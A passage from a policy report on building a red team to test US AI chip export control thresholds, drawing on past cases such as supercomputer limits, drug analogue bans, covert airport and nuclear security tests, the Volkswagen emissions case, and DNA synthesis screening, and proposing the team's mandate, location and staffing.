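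The later increases had a weaker basis. The law required the President's reports to cover every potential military use of computers up to the new limit. GAO counted 172 such uses below 28,000 MTOPS, and the August 2000 report covered 22 of them. The Defense Department agency responsible for that part told GAO that it lacked the resources to do its own review and had relied on the 1998 Stanford study. The new limit of 28,000 MTOPS was just above the performance of a 26,000 MTOPS machine that the industry was about to sell. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS reportedly matched a popular server with 32 Intel processors, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis. In effect, the government kept the half of the Stanford method that tracked what was on sale and largely neglected the half that worked out which military uses each increase would make possible.

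### Clusters and the new measure

Meanwhile, users had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that worked together on one problem. A Commerce advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters made from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the license limit for civilian buyers in China at the time. Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Still, GAO concluded in 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective. Goodman and colleagues had anticipated the problem, but they gave clusters minimal weight in their calculations and recommended further study.

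GAO also reported that MTOPS had become a poor measure even of single machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory and the way processors were connected. GAO recommended a panel of experts to look for alternatives. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no documents to show it. Commerce convened a panel in 2004, and a new measure took effect on April 24, 2006, more than five years after the recommendation. Some of the government's changes to the MTOPS threshold had been only about six months apart.

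The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. It gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and at the time were typical of specially built supercomputers:

adjusted peak performance = (0.9 × peak speed of vector processors) + (0.3 × peak speed of other processors)

The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second after weighting. The limit is 0.75. A vector computer with a peak speed of two teraflops scores 1.8 and exceeds the limit, while a cluster of ordinary processors with the same peak speed scores 0.6.

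Officials had also considered including memory or connection speed in the formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the alternatives raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The new formula did not bring clusters under export controls either. The agencies set the limit high enough to allow for the clusters China already had, and concentrated on specialized machines.

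GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not determine why the agencies had chosen 0.75 over the other limits considered, because the agencies had not documented how they decided. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, all but one would no longer need a license under the new limit. The Defense Department answered that military uses were too numerous and changed too fast for a complete analysis.

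In 2006, officials based adjusted peak performance on 64-bit arithmetic. They left out shorter numbers because cheap processors handled them well and counting them inflated the scores of ordinary computers. AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the speed that makes them valuable adds nothing to their adjusted peak performance. Officials could not have been expected to worry about this at the time. Today's measure, total processing performance, does count that speed. A measure that suits one purpose may no longer work when the purpose changes, so a red team should test what a formula leaves out as well as the threshold attached to it.

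Reaching international agreement added more time. The United States adopted adjusted peak performance through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. The group agreed on the new measure in December 2005, and the United States issued a rule adopting it about four months later. The group agreed to raise the limit again in December 2009, but the President's report on that change did not reach Congress until February 7, 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a reprint of the official summary.

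### How far the computer case applies to chips

The lower half of the Stanford method transfers well to AI chips. A performance limit below that of the chips Huawei can supply in quantity will do little to restrict Chinese buyers, so a red team needs to estimate that supply regularly. Mass-market sales through many dealers, the other source of uncontrollable computers, matter less for AI chips because a few companies make the most advanced ones and most go to large data centers.

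The method can set an upper bound on the limit only if the rule has a military purpose. An analyst can then estimate how much computing a particular weapon design needs and place the limit below that amount. If the purpose is to keep as large a lead as possible over China, there is no minimum amount to stay below, because any additional computing helps a competitor. The method then gives no reason to prefer one limit over a lower one.

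Clusters are also a more basic problem for chip controls than they were for computer controls. Linking ordinary computers was an improvised alternative to buying a supercomputer, whereas manufacturers design AI chips to work in groups of thousands. A limit on each chip restricts a buyer only to the extent that using more of the weaker chips is more expensive, uses more electricity and takes longer.

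### Temporary bans on new drugs

Computer makers mostly outgrew the limits through ordinary business, but makers of synthetic drugs set out to avoid the law, much as chip companies do with design-arounds. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. The strictest, Schedule I, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. To add a drug permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) needs a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department and has to complete a full rulemaking. In the meantime, a chemist can change a few atoms and produce an unlisted substance with much the same effect.

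In 1984 Congress created a faster route that lets the government place a substance in Schedule I temporarily, on 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The government need consider only three of the eight factors required for a permanent decision. A temporary order originally lasted one year, with a possible six-month extension. In 2012 Congress lengthened this to two years, with a possible one-year extension. The DEA must finish the full evaluation before the order expires or let the ban lapse.

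The DEA used the faster route against synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the active ingredient of cannabis and which shops sold under names such as "Spice". US customs officers first found them in late 2008. The DEA gave notice in November 2010 that it would ban five of them, and the ban took effect on March 1, 2011, 14 weeks after the notice but more than two years after the discovery. In July 2012 Congress banned several chemical families of these drugs. Sellers turned to compounds such as XLR-11, whose structure was outside those families, and the DEA banned XLR-11 in May 2013.

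Emergency powers of this kind shorten only the last stages of the lag. They don't help an agency notice a new product sooner, and if an order names particular products, the agency has to issue another for the next variant. BIS has comparable tools for acting quickly on chips, including letters to individual companies. It would be useful to add an automatic expiry date to some of them, because officials would then have to check whether an emergency measure had worked.

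### Analogue laws and class-wide bans

Congress tried to cover future variants with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The law treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, it has or is meant to have a similar effect, and the seller intends it for human consumption. In principle, the law covers a new variant without delay, from the day someone makes it.

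Under the federal analogue law, prosecutors have to prove in each trial that a substance is similar to a controlled drug, and chemists disagree about what counts as similar. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the law unconstitutionally vague as applied to a drug called AET, after experts disagreed about whether its structure was similar to a controlled drug's. Other courts have generally upheld the law. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or which features made it an analogue. Sellers also labeled their products "not for human consumption" and marketed them as incense or bath salts.

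A similar law for chips would require a license for any product with substantially the same capability as a restricted one. It would have covered the A800 and H800 from the start if the relevant capability was training large models. But exporters would have to guess how BIS or a court would interpret "substantially the same." Cautious companies would stop selling harmless products or ask BIS for a ruling on each one, while bolder ones would ship without asking. The vagueness is probably easier to reduce for chips than for drugs, because engineers can run the same AI model on two chips and compare the results. BIS would still have to specify which model to use and how large a difference counts, which would amount to setting another threshold.

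A class-wide ban covers any substance that fits a definition, so no one has to prove that the substance is similar to a drug already banned. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned every unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl, a powerful opioid, by one or more of five specified changes to the molecule. The order took effect less than six weeks after the DEA gave notice of it. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025.

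Police laboratories reported far fewer new fentanyl variants after the order, although China's own class-wide ban in May 2019 may partly explain the drop. But annual US deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 70,000 in 2021, mainly because of ordinary illicit fentanyl, which the law already controlled. Some suppliers also moved to nitazenes, opioids with a different basic structure. The order seems to have blocked one kind of substitution without reducing the overall harm. An agency that counted only the design-arounds it had stopped would likewise overestimate the effect of its chip rules if buyers switched to smuggling or rented computing power.

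Researchers objected that the class included substances nobody had tested. Some might be harmless, and others might block the effects of opioids and help treat overdoses. Scientists need a special registration and secure storage to study a Schedule I drug, which can discourage the research that would show whether a substance belongs on the list. The 2025 law eased some of these requirements.

Overly broad classes would do more harm in chip rules than in drug law. Schedule I drugs by definition have no accepted medical use, so a mistaken listing mainly affects researchers and defendants, while a mistaken chip definition can stop sales of products that hospitals, car makers and telephone companies use every day. BIS does have an advantage over the DEA, which often learns about a new drug from a seizure or a death. A handful of known companies design the leading AI chips, so BIS can ask them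 what they could build before it settles on a definition.

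## What adversarial tests found in other regulated fields

Computer makers and drug sellers exposed weak definitions in the course of doing business. In several other fields, investigators deliberately tested safeguards by trying to defeat them. Most found serious failures, but the responses ranged from fixing the problem before the results became public to changing nothing.

### Buying controlled goods under a false name

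GAO ran the test most relevant to chip controls. Between May 2008 and June 2009, its investigators set up a fake company, with a website and rented mailboxes, and tried to obtain military and dual-use goods from American manufacturers and distributors. They chose the goods by reviewing past smuggling cases and asking government agencies what terrorists and foreign governments wanted.

Kutz (2009), in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, described twelve cases to a House subcommittee. Ten were purchases totaling about $14,300, including a $735 switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon and a $3,146 gyroscope chip of a kind used in guided missiles. One distributor that sold night-vision scopes only to soldiers and police signed up the investigators' fake company as a dealer. Another lent the investigators two encrypted military radios and offered one of them a sales job. In the remaining case,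 they settled for a price quote because the item cost more than $7,500.

The investigators then mailed nonworking copies of some items, with false shipping documents, to a country known for re-exporting such goods. Foreign officials who knew about the test confirmed that the boxes arrived unopened.

The purchases revealed a gap in the rules. Export controls did not cover sales within the United States, and a seller with no reason to suspect an export had no duty to check the buyer. Sending the real goods abroad without a license would have been illegal, so the shipments showed that enforcement was weak. Officials at the State and Commerce Departments were not surprised that the packages got through, and enforcement officials said it was impossible to search every package leaving the country. Kutz concluded that the government had to stop such goods at the point of sale. But the testimony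 contained no formal recommendations that an agency would have had to answer. The changes it mentions came from companies, including a manufacturer that dropped a distributor for selling infrared flag patches without asking for military identification.

A careful reader of the regulations could have found the domestic-sales gap without buying anything. The purchases added evidence of how cheap and easy the gap was to use, which skeptical officials often want to know.

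### Airport screening before and after 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created its Red Team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. The team's four to eight agents tried to get simulated bombs and weapons past airport security. Airlines ran the checkpoints at the time, usually through contractors. The FAA's field offices also tested the checkpoints, but under standard rules that the contractors knew. According to DOT OIG (2002), the Transportation Department's inspector general, a field office had to put its simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The Red Team hid its devices among other belongings.

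In 1996 the team planned to send 60 suitcases with simulated explosives through US airlines' baggage screening in Frankfurt. Screeners missed the first 13. The team paused for a few months so that the airlines could improve, but screeners then missed another 18, and the FAA ended the exercise. Even 31 tests are enough to show a failure this severe, because screeners who caught one device in ten would have had less than a 4 percent chance of missing all 31.

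The FAA did act on some of the Red Team's findings, though nobody told the team. The Office of Special Counsel (2003), a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, learned that managers had expected poor results and wanted data to persuade Congress to pay for better explosives detectors. Airports later received the detectors. FAA staff also used X-ray images of the missed bags to train screeners.

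Most findings had less effect. The FAA sent airlines letters of correction and imposed some fines, but it held that the team's results could not support an enforcement case because the tests were harder than the standard the airlines had to meet. Headquarters did not track whether anyone fixed the problems, and it often failed to send copies of its letters to the field offices that were supposed to follow up. A red team for chip rules will face the same legal limit, since design-arounds are lawful and the agency can respond only by changing the rule.

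One team member, Bogdan Dzakovic, accused managers of suppressing the results to protect the airlines. In *The Paul Revere Forum*, he says the team succeeded at checkpoints in 1998 at least 85 percent of the time in most cases, and 97 percent of the time at one airport. The inspector general confirmed that security had failed at high rates throughout the team's existence but found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. The Office of Special Counsel called the program grossly mismanaged and said the effect on security was the same whether or not there had been a deliberate cover-up.

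After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress made a new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responsible for screening. The TSA set up its own covert testing unit and excluded every former Red Team member, although the inspector general had blamed the team's managers. It also promised a system to track recommendations.

Screeners were still failing in 2015, when undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general got banned items through in 67 of 70 tests, a figure officials confirmed to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). The testers were auditors with no special training. In testimony to Congress, Inspector General Roth blamed a mixture of equipment, procedures and human error, and said the results were consistent across all eight airports (*TSA*, 2015).

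This time, the homeland security secretary ordered a plan of action within 24 hours of seeing preliminary results. He also reassigned the TSA's acting head (GBH, *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures*, 2015) and ordered new procedures and retraining. Yet when the inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017, screening failed more than half the time. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that a source, asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, said that was "in the ballpark". The full results of both rounds are secret, so outsiders can't tell how similar the tests were, but two years of urgent attention apparently produced only a modest improvement.

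GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) helps explain why. In 2015 the TSA created a process for fixing system-wide weaknesses. Its headquarters testers submitted nine, and by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases it took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. After GAO's review, the TSA gave itself 60 days to name a responsible office and set out a plan. It also began reviewing each case every quarter and referring missed deadlines to its top leadership. GAO then marked its recommendations as implemented, which confirms that the TSA adopted the procedures but not that it now fixes weaknesses faster.

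### A finding that officials could not read

In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began letting passengers keep their shoes on during screening. Seven weeks later, its inspector general sent Secretary Kristi Noem an urgent warning. His undercover testers had found that TSA scanners could not effectively screen shoes, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes-on policy* (2026). The testers had found a fault in the policy that even perfectly diligent screeners could not have corrected.

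The problem was noticed quickly, but the response stalled. The department classified the key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 named people, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. None of the 13 was in the TSA's leadership, so the officials who would have had to fix the problem could not read about it. The inspector general issued his final report on November 1, 2025, and the department had 90 days to say whether it agreed. It had not answered by March 4, 2026, although Noem had told Congress under oath that the department had already carried out all the recommendations.

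The policy was still in force more than a year after the warning. In November 2026 Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, defended it at a House hearing and said it had never put travelers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*). He may have had good reasons, such as other layers of security, but the public can't judge them because the evidence is secret and there has been no formal response.

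### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at US nuclear power plants by staging attacks with simulated weapons. The attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor. The plant has to defeat attackers with the numbers, weapons and skills set out in an official description called the "design basis threat".

During the 1990s, the NRC found significant weaknesses at 27 of the first 57 plants it tested, meaning that real attackers could have put the reactor core at risk. The plants had these weaknesses even though they knew the test dates months ahead. GAO reported in 2003 that many plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, and that the NRC tested each plant only about once every eight years. The NRC canceled the program in 1998 to save money but restored it within months, after the press reported the decision.

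In 2005, Congress made the exercises much harder to cancel or ignore by requiring the NRC to hold them at every plant at least once every three years and to ensure that operators correct serious defects in their defenses. The NRC must also report the results to Congress each year, in public and classified versions. Of the testing programs described here, this one carries the clearest duty to act on the results.

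The law also told the NRC to limit conflicts of interest. In 2004 the industry's trade association had hired the security company Wackenhut, which guarded nearly half of the country's nuclear power plants, to supply the mock attackers. That January, the Energy Department's inspector general had reported on a 2003 exercise at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee where Wackenhut provided the guards. Shortly before the exercise, two of the company's employees had seen computer simulations of the attacks their colleagues were about to face, so the guards' good results were worthless as evidence.

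A mock attack, however realistic, can't show whether the design basis threat is severe enough. GAO examined that question separately in 2006 and found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a proposed update after the industry objected. This gave the impression that the NRC had considered what plants could afford to defend against as well as what terrorists might do. A plant could pass every exercise and still be unprepared for a likely attack. Similarly, inspectors could confirm that every exported chip was below a performance threshold that was set too high.

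### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Regulators used to measure car emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in the western United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned the tests. It expected the cars to be clean because US limits were strict, and it hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

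One Volkswagen emitted about 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and a BMW generally met it. The two Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California state laboratory, so the researchers could rule out a simple fault in the cars. They published the results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating.

California and federal regulators asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California tested updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the difference. In September 2015, 16 months after the study, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognized the laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.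 About 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide had the software.

The wider European diesel record is a closer parallel to chip design-arounds than the Volkswagen case, because Volkswagen had broken the law. In 2016, government tests in Germany, France and Britain found that many manufacturers' diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Several companies defended this by citing an exception that let them reduce emission controls to protect the engine. European courts later interpreted the exception narrowly, but the cars had official approval for years before that.

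The European Union then required new car models to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory, starting in September 2017. The European Commission had been working on a road test since 2011, when its own research center published road measurements several times above the limits, and the scandal sped up that work. In October 2015, less than six weeks after the US announcement, EU governments agreed on the road limits. New models could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometer, or 168 milligrams. From 2020 the multiple for new models was to fall to 1.5. The road test became mandatory about six years after the 2011 measurements.

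### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order use software that compares customers' orders with known threats to check whether they could produce a dangerous protein. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the software would still recognize dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned.

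Wittmann and colleagues found that screening tools often missed altered sequences, letting thousands through. One member of the team, Jacob Beal, works at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the tools. He ran 10,000 altered versions of a single toxin through it, and it caught almost none, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The team and the software developers then updated the tools, which caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, as Donlon reported in the trade press. The team tested computer predictions and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the altered versions would have been harmful.

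Wittmann and colleagues borrowed their disclosure process from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. The team worked with four DNA synthesis companies on the tests and the repairs, and published in October 2025, once updated software was in use. They left the most sensitive data and methods out of the paper. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews researchers' requests to see them.

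The software could miss more than the remaining 3 percent. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert pointed out that the tools look for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist is much harder. Chip regulators face a similar problem when they write thresholds around the designs on sale today.

### What made authorities act

| Case | Who ran the test | Independence from the tested body | Access | Secrecy | Duty to respond | Repair time |
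|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export purchases, 2008–2009 | GAO | High | That of an ordinary buyer | Public, with sellers unnamed | None, as GAO made no formal recommendations | No official repair in the testimony |
| FAA Red Team, 1990–2001 | FAA headquarters unit | Separate from the airlines, but not from the FAA | Undercover, usually unannounced | Restricted | Weak, with no tracking | Problems lasted until Congress replaced the system |
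| TSA checkpoints, 2015 | Department's inspector general | High, though in the same department | Undercover | Secret, but the failure rate leaked | Formal reply to recommendations | Orders within a day, but high failure rates two years later |
| Shoes-on policy, 2025 | Department's inspector general | High, though in the same department | Undercover | Key finding limited to 13 people | Reply due in 90 days, but missed | Policy unchanged after 14 months |
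| Nuclear power plants | NRC, with attackers hired by the industry from 2004 | Mixed | Detailed plant knowledge, with advance notice to guards | Details secret, with a public summary | Required by law since 2005 | Varies by plant |
| Volkswagen, 2013–2015 | University researchers for a nonprofit | High | Ordinary cars on public roads | Public | None for the study, but regulators could refuse approval | 16 months to an admission |
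| DNA screening | Microsoft researchers with software developers and DNA companies | Low | Direct use of the software | Confidential until repaired | Voluntary | Before publication |

Independence seems to matter mainly for getting honest results. At Y-12 the guards' employer saw the plan of attack, so the exercise was no longer a valid test. But officials can still ignore independent testers. GAO had no stake in the export system, and its testimony records no official repair. The DNA team included people who had built the software, and they fixed it before publishing. The repair was easy for them and would make customers trust the product more. An agency has much weaker reasons to cooperate if it has to admit a mistake in its own rule or reopen an argument with other departments.

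In the Volkswagen case, regulators got an answer because they could refuse to let the company sell its new cars. The NRC has similar power over plants, which need its license to operate. BIS doesn't need a license that anyone could withhold. If a red team finds a gap in a chip rule, BIS has to fix its own mistake, so a duty to respond will achieve little unless someone above BIS enforces it. The 90-day deadline on the shoes-on policy had little effect because the head of the department ignored it. Where the team belongs in government therefore depends partly on who can make BIS respond.

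Secrecy did the most damage when it kept findings from the people who could act on them. Bogdan Dzakovic told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that abuse of secrecy allows weaknesses to persist (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003). The DNA team withheld dangerous details from the public but gave them to everyone who needed to make a repair. Because of the risk of stockpiling, that approach suits chip controls better than publishing findings openly, as was done with the Volkswagen results. The people who draft the rule must receive the findings, and a later public summary would make it harder for an agency to suppress them.

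These comparisons rest on seven cases that became public, often because something had gone badly wrong. They would not include secret programs that found a weakness and fixed it, so they probably make testing look less effective than it is.

Most of the tests examined whether screeners, guards or customs officers could enforce a rule. More training or better equipment might have helped them do so. The Volkswagen and DNA tests also examined the measure the authorities or companies relied on, as a red team for chip thresholds would have to do. Both compared the official result with the outcome the safeguard was meant to control. The car researchers compared laboratory emissions with emissions on the road, and the DNA team checked whether software that recognized a dangerous protein would also recognize a redesigned version. The equivalent for a chip is to compare its score under the rule with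 its speed at running or training an actual AI model.

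## Giving the team a mandate, a place in government and staff

Career staff at BIS warned Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, that a 2025 rule on subsidiaries of sanctioned companies would be hard to implement, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Transport Topics' reprint of a Bloomberg report. BIS issued the rule anyway. Within days China announced sweeping limits on rare earth magnet exports, citing the rule as one reason, and the US government soon suspended the rule as part of a trade truce. A person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this account, including the staff warning. Officials could ignore or deny a red team's warnings just as easily unless a written mandate specified whom the team serves, which rules it reviews, what information it can demand, and who must respond to its findings and by when.

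### What the mandate has to settle

The team should serve the Commerce Secretary rather than the under secretary, even though the under secretary oversees both the drafters and the licensing officers. An official who has championed a rule has little reason to welcome criticism of it, and the Secretary can order the under secretary to respond. The Secretary cannot order other departments to respond, though, and the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) wrote the remote-access rule of November 2026. The NSC should therefore receive the findings too.

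The team should have to review every draft rule that sets or changes a threshold, definition or exception for AI chips, their memory or remote access to them, whichever department writes it. The government has issued one or two major chip rules a year since 2022, so a small team could manage this. The team should also recheck the rules in force at least once a year, as the Stanford researchers recommended for computer limits.

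A compulsory review could add to the implementation lag. At the rate Nvidia was selling A800s and H800s in the third quarter of 2023, a two-week delay to the new rule would have let it sell about 13,000 more chips. The team should review the draft at the same time as other departments. In an emergency, the Secretary could publish a rule before the review is finished, provided the team completes it within, say, 30 days of publication.

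The team's access to information needs equal care. In June 2025, GAO reported that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State could not easily see everything BIS knew about the license applications they were reviewing. BIS kept its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few staff in those departments could use, and Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Officials said they had sometimes recommended refusing a license just to trigger a dispute procedure that would get them more information.

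Those departments have a formal role in licensing. A new team without one would probably fare worse unless its mandate listed the information it could see. The list should include the draft rule, a written statement of its purpose, license applications, the advance notifications that exporters of some chips must file, and intelligence on what Chinese companies can make. The team would also want to ask American companies about chips they are still designing, but the companies would probably answer only if they trusted the government to keep their plans secret.

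A named official should have to answer each important finding in writing. One workable schedule would give the team ten working days to report on a draft and the drafters another ten to accept each finding or reject it with a reason. Unanswered findings would go to the Secretary but would not block the rule. A reasoned rejection is a good outcome, since the drafters may know something about allies or enforcement that the team doesn't.

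The drafters should also have to tell the team if they later drop a fix they had accepted. Defense officials gave GAO seven examples of licenses where they said BIS had removed conditions the departments had already agreed on. The officials found out only when they looked up the old licenses while reviewing new applications. BIS said it had removed conditions from five of the seven, because the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale.

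### Proposals for a standing team

No US agency appears to have a team with this mandate. The closest body is probably BIS's Emerging Technology Steering Committee, where BIS works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State to identify new technologies to control and to develop possible limits for them. Its members propose controls, so they would be poorly placed to red-team them.

In the spring of 2025, IFP proposed a technical team at the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Under the plan, the Commerce Secretary or the NSC would give it an explicit national security mission. Its staff would use information such as unreleased AI models and the specifications of foreign chips to forecast developments. They would report to national security officials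 on request and advise on the technical parameters in export rules.

IFP argues that such a team could have warned officials about inference chips and the rise of DeepSeek. That is plausible, but outside analysts published a warning about the H20 chip 17 months before the government restricted it. The plan would give officials better forecasts, but it would not oblige anyone to act on them or require the team to review draft rules.

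Under David Bray's proposal for the Stimson Center, the government could not issue a technology policy until a standing team of people and AI systems had examined how adversaries might exploit it, and the NSC would take this analysis into account. Bray's idea of failure also covers more than gaps in the text of a rule. His examples include China's restriction of gallium and germanium exports after the US chip controls, and Russia's sales pitch that its rocket engines came with fewer restrictions than American technology. China's response to the subsidiaries rule shows that retaliation can matter more than a loophole.

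Bray's requirement would also cover policies on data storage, technology transfer and critical infrastructure, which would overwhelm a small team. He expects the team to reduce the back-and-forth among departments by giving them all the same analysis. This would help when departments disagree about facts. But according to Allen, the departments that delayed the memory rule disagreed about how aggressive to be, and a shared technical report would not have settled that.

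Paul Triolo makes the opposite complaint, that the controls cover far too much. In his Asia Society essay *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he recommends a standing industry panel to advise on the effects of any rule change, along with regular reviews of the thresholds. He points out that the October 2022 rule treated 16/14-nanometer manufacturing as advanced when leading companies had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometers. An industry panel would surely have told BIS this, but the threshold could still have been right, because a factory can make chips worth controlling without using the newest process.

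Triolo is a partner at a business consultancy, and IFP campaigns for tighter controls. A team that followed either design might well concentrate on the errors its sponsor already worries about. The mandate should require the team to look for both gaps and over-control.

BIS already gets technical advice from committees of industry representatives. Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association told one committee in 2025 that the members were usually "compliance-oriented folks" who might not know their companies' long-term plans, Export Compliance Daily reported. A red team would most need to know about those plans.

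Members of Congress have proposed stronger advisory committees. A Senate bill from Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim would create new committees on chips, AI and other technologies. Committee members would sign nondisclosure agreements and serve three-year terms, according to *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, published by Cramer's office. In June 2026, an amendment offered in the U.S. House of Representatives would have had such committees advise on technical parameters and on whether existing and proposed controls achieve US policy. That is close to a red team's job, but part-time advisers would have little time to run tests.

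### Where the team could sit

The table compares five possible homes. The entries are judgments, and a determined Secretary or president could change several of them.

| Home | Pay | Access to company secrets | Independence from drafters | Influence on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Ordinary federal scale, unless Congress allows more | Best, through license files and notifications | Low | High if the under secretary listens |
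| CAISI, at NIST | Flexible and high by federal standards | Good relations with industry, but no automatic access to BIS files | Moderate | Depends on the Secretary |
| NSC | Often that of the staff member's home agency | Only through departments | Low for rules it helps to write | Highest, but can vanish with a change of president |
| Intelligence agency | Varies by agency | Strong on foreign companies, weak on American ones | High | Indirect, through classified reports |
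| Outside laboratory | Can be closer to industry's | Only by agreement | High | Low unless officials must respond |

BIS has the files and writes most of the rules, so a team there could raise a problem while the text was still easy to change. The team's members, though, would depend for their careers on the people whose work they criticized. The NSC can make departments respond, but its small staff handles many other crises, and it would have been reviewing its own work on the remote-access rule.

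The case for involving the intelligence agencies is partly historical. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* cites declassified documents showing that the CIA and other intelligence agencies helped substantially with export enforcement during the Cold War, and argues that this capacity has since withered. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, recommends placing intelligence staff alongside BIS's lawyers and engineers. Both papers are mainly about catching violations. For a red team, intelligence is most useful for estimating what Huawei can produce, and one or two people on loan from the agencies could supply that.

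An outside laboratory, such as one of the Energy Department's, could test chips and speak freely. The Stanford computer studies show that outsiders can influence a limit but may lack the data they need.

IFP prefers NIST because it can pay well, specializes in measurement and has industry's trust. Companies may trust NIST partly because it does not restrict anyone's sales. If they began to see CAISI as part of export control, they might share less with it, including about the safety of their AI models. A promise that CAISI would not pass companies' information to enforcement staff might reduce this risk, but it would be hard to keep if the information revealed a crime.

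CAISI looks like the best place for the team, provided that the Commerce Secretary assigns the work and two or three team members are stationed at BIS with access to its files. Both are part of the Commerce Department, so the Secretary can order BIS to share draft rules and CAISI to review them. The choice is close, because a team inside BIS would at least hear about new rules in time if the Secretary took little interest.

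### The staff BIS has now

Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes rules and decides on licenses, had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. Between 2013 and 2023, the license applications it processed rose 53 percent, to almost 38,000. BIS as a whole gained 182 positions by 2024, but 104 of them went to a new office that protects communications and computing supply chains from foreign threats, and nearly all the rest to enforcement.

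GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS had intended a 2016 study to guide its budgets through fiscal 2022, but its budget requests stopped mentioning the study after fiscal 2017. Officials could not tell GAO how they had used it since then, because the employees involved had left. In 2024 BIS estimated that it needed more technical experts, but it did not give GAO the model behind the estimate.

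The shortage then worsened. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, including several engineers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Ten of its twelve most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Bloomberg counted the departures partly from LinkedIn profiles, so its figures are approximate, but Office of Personnel Management data also show that staff numbers across BIS have fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that it aimed to add 100 staff by July.

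BIS has so few engineers left that it could staff a red team quickly only by taking people from licensing. The average wait for a license to send chips to allied countries was 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in the Transport Topics reprint. The average for all BIS licenses in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. Moving engineers out of licensing would probably lengthen the wait, so the team needs new positions.

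### What Congress has done about engineers

BIS has twice asked for more engineers. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) included $6 million for 19 specialized engineers. For fiscal 2027, BIS asked for $11.7 million for 38 engineers. Kessler told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that these engineers would "support enforcement" by doing the technical work behind it. They would also testify in criminal cases, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Some of them might be well qualified to test rules, but BIS has planned other work for them.

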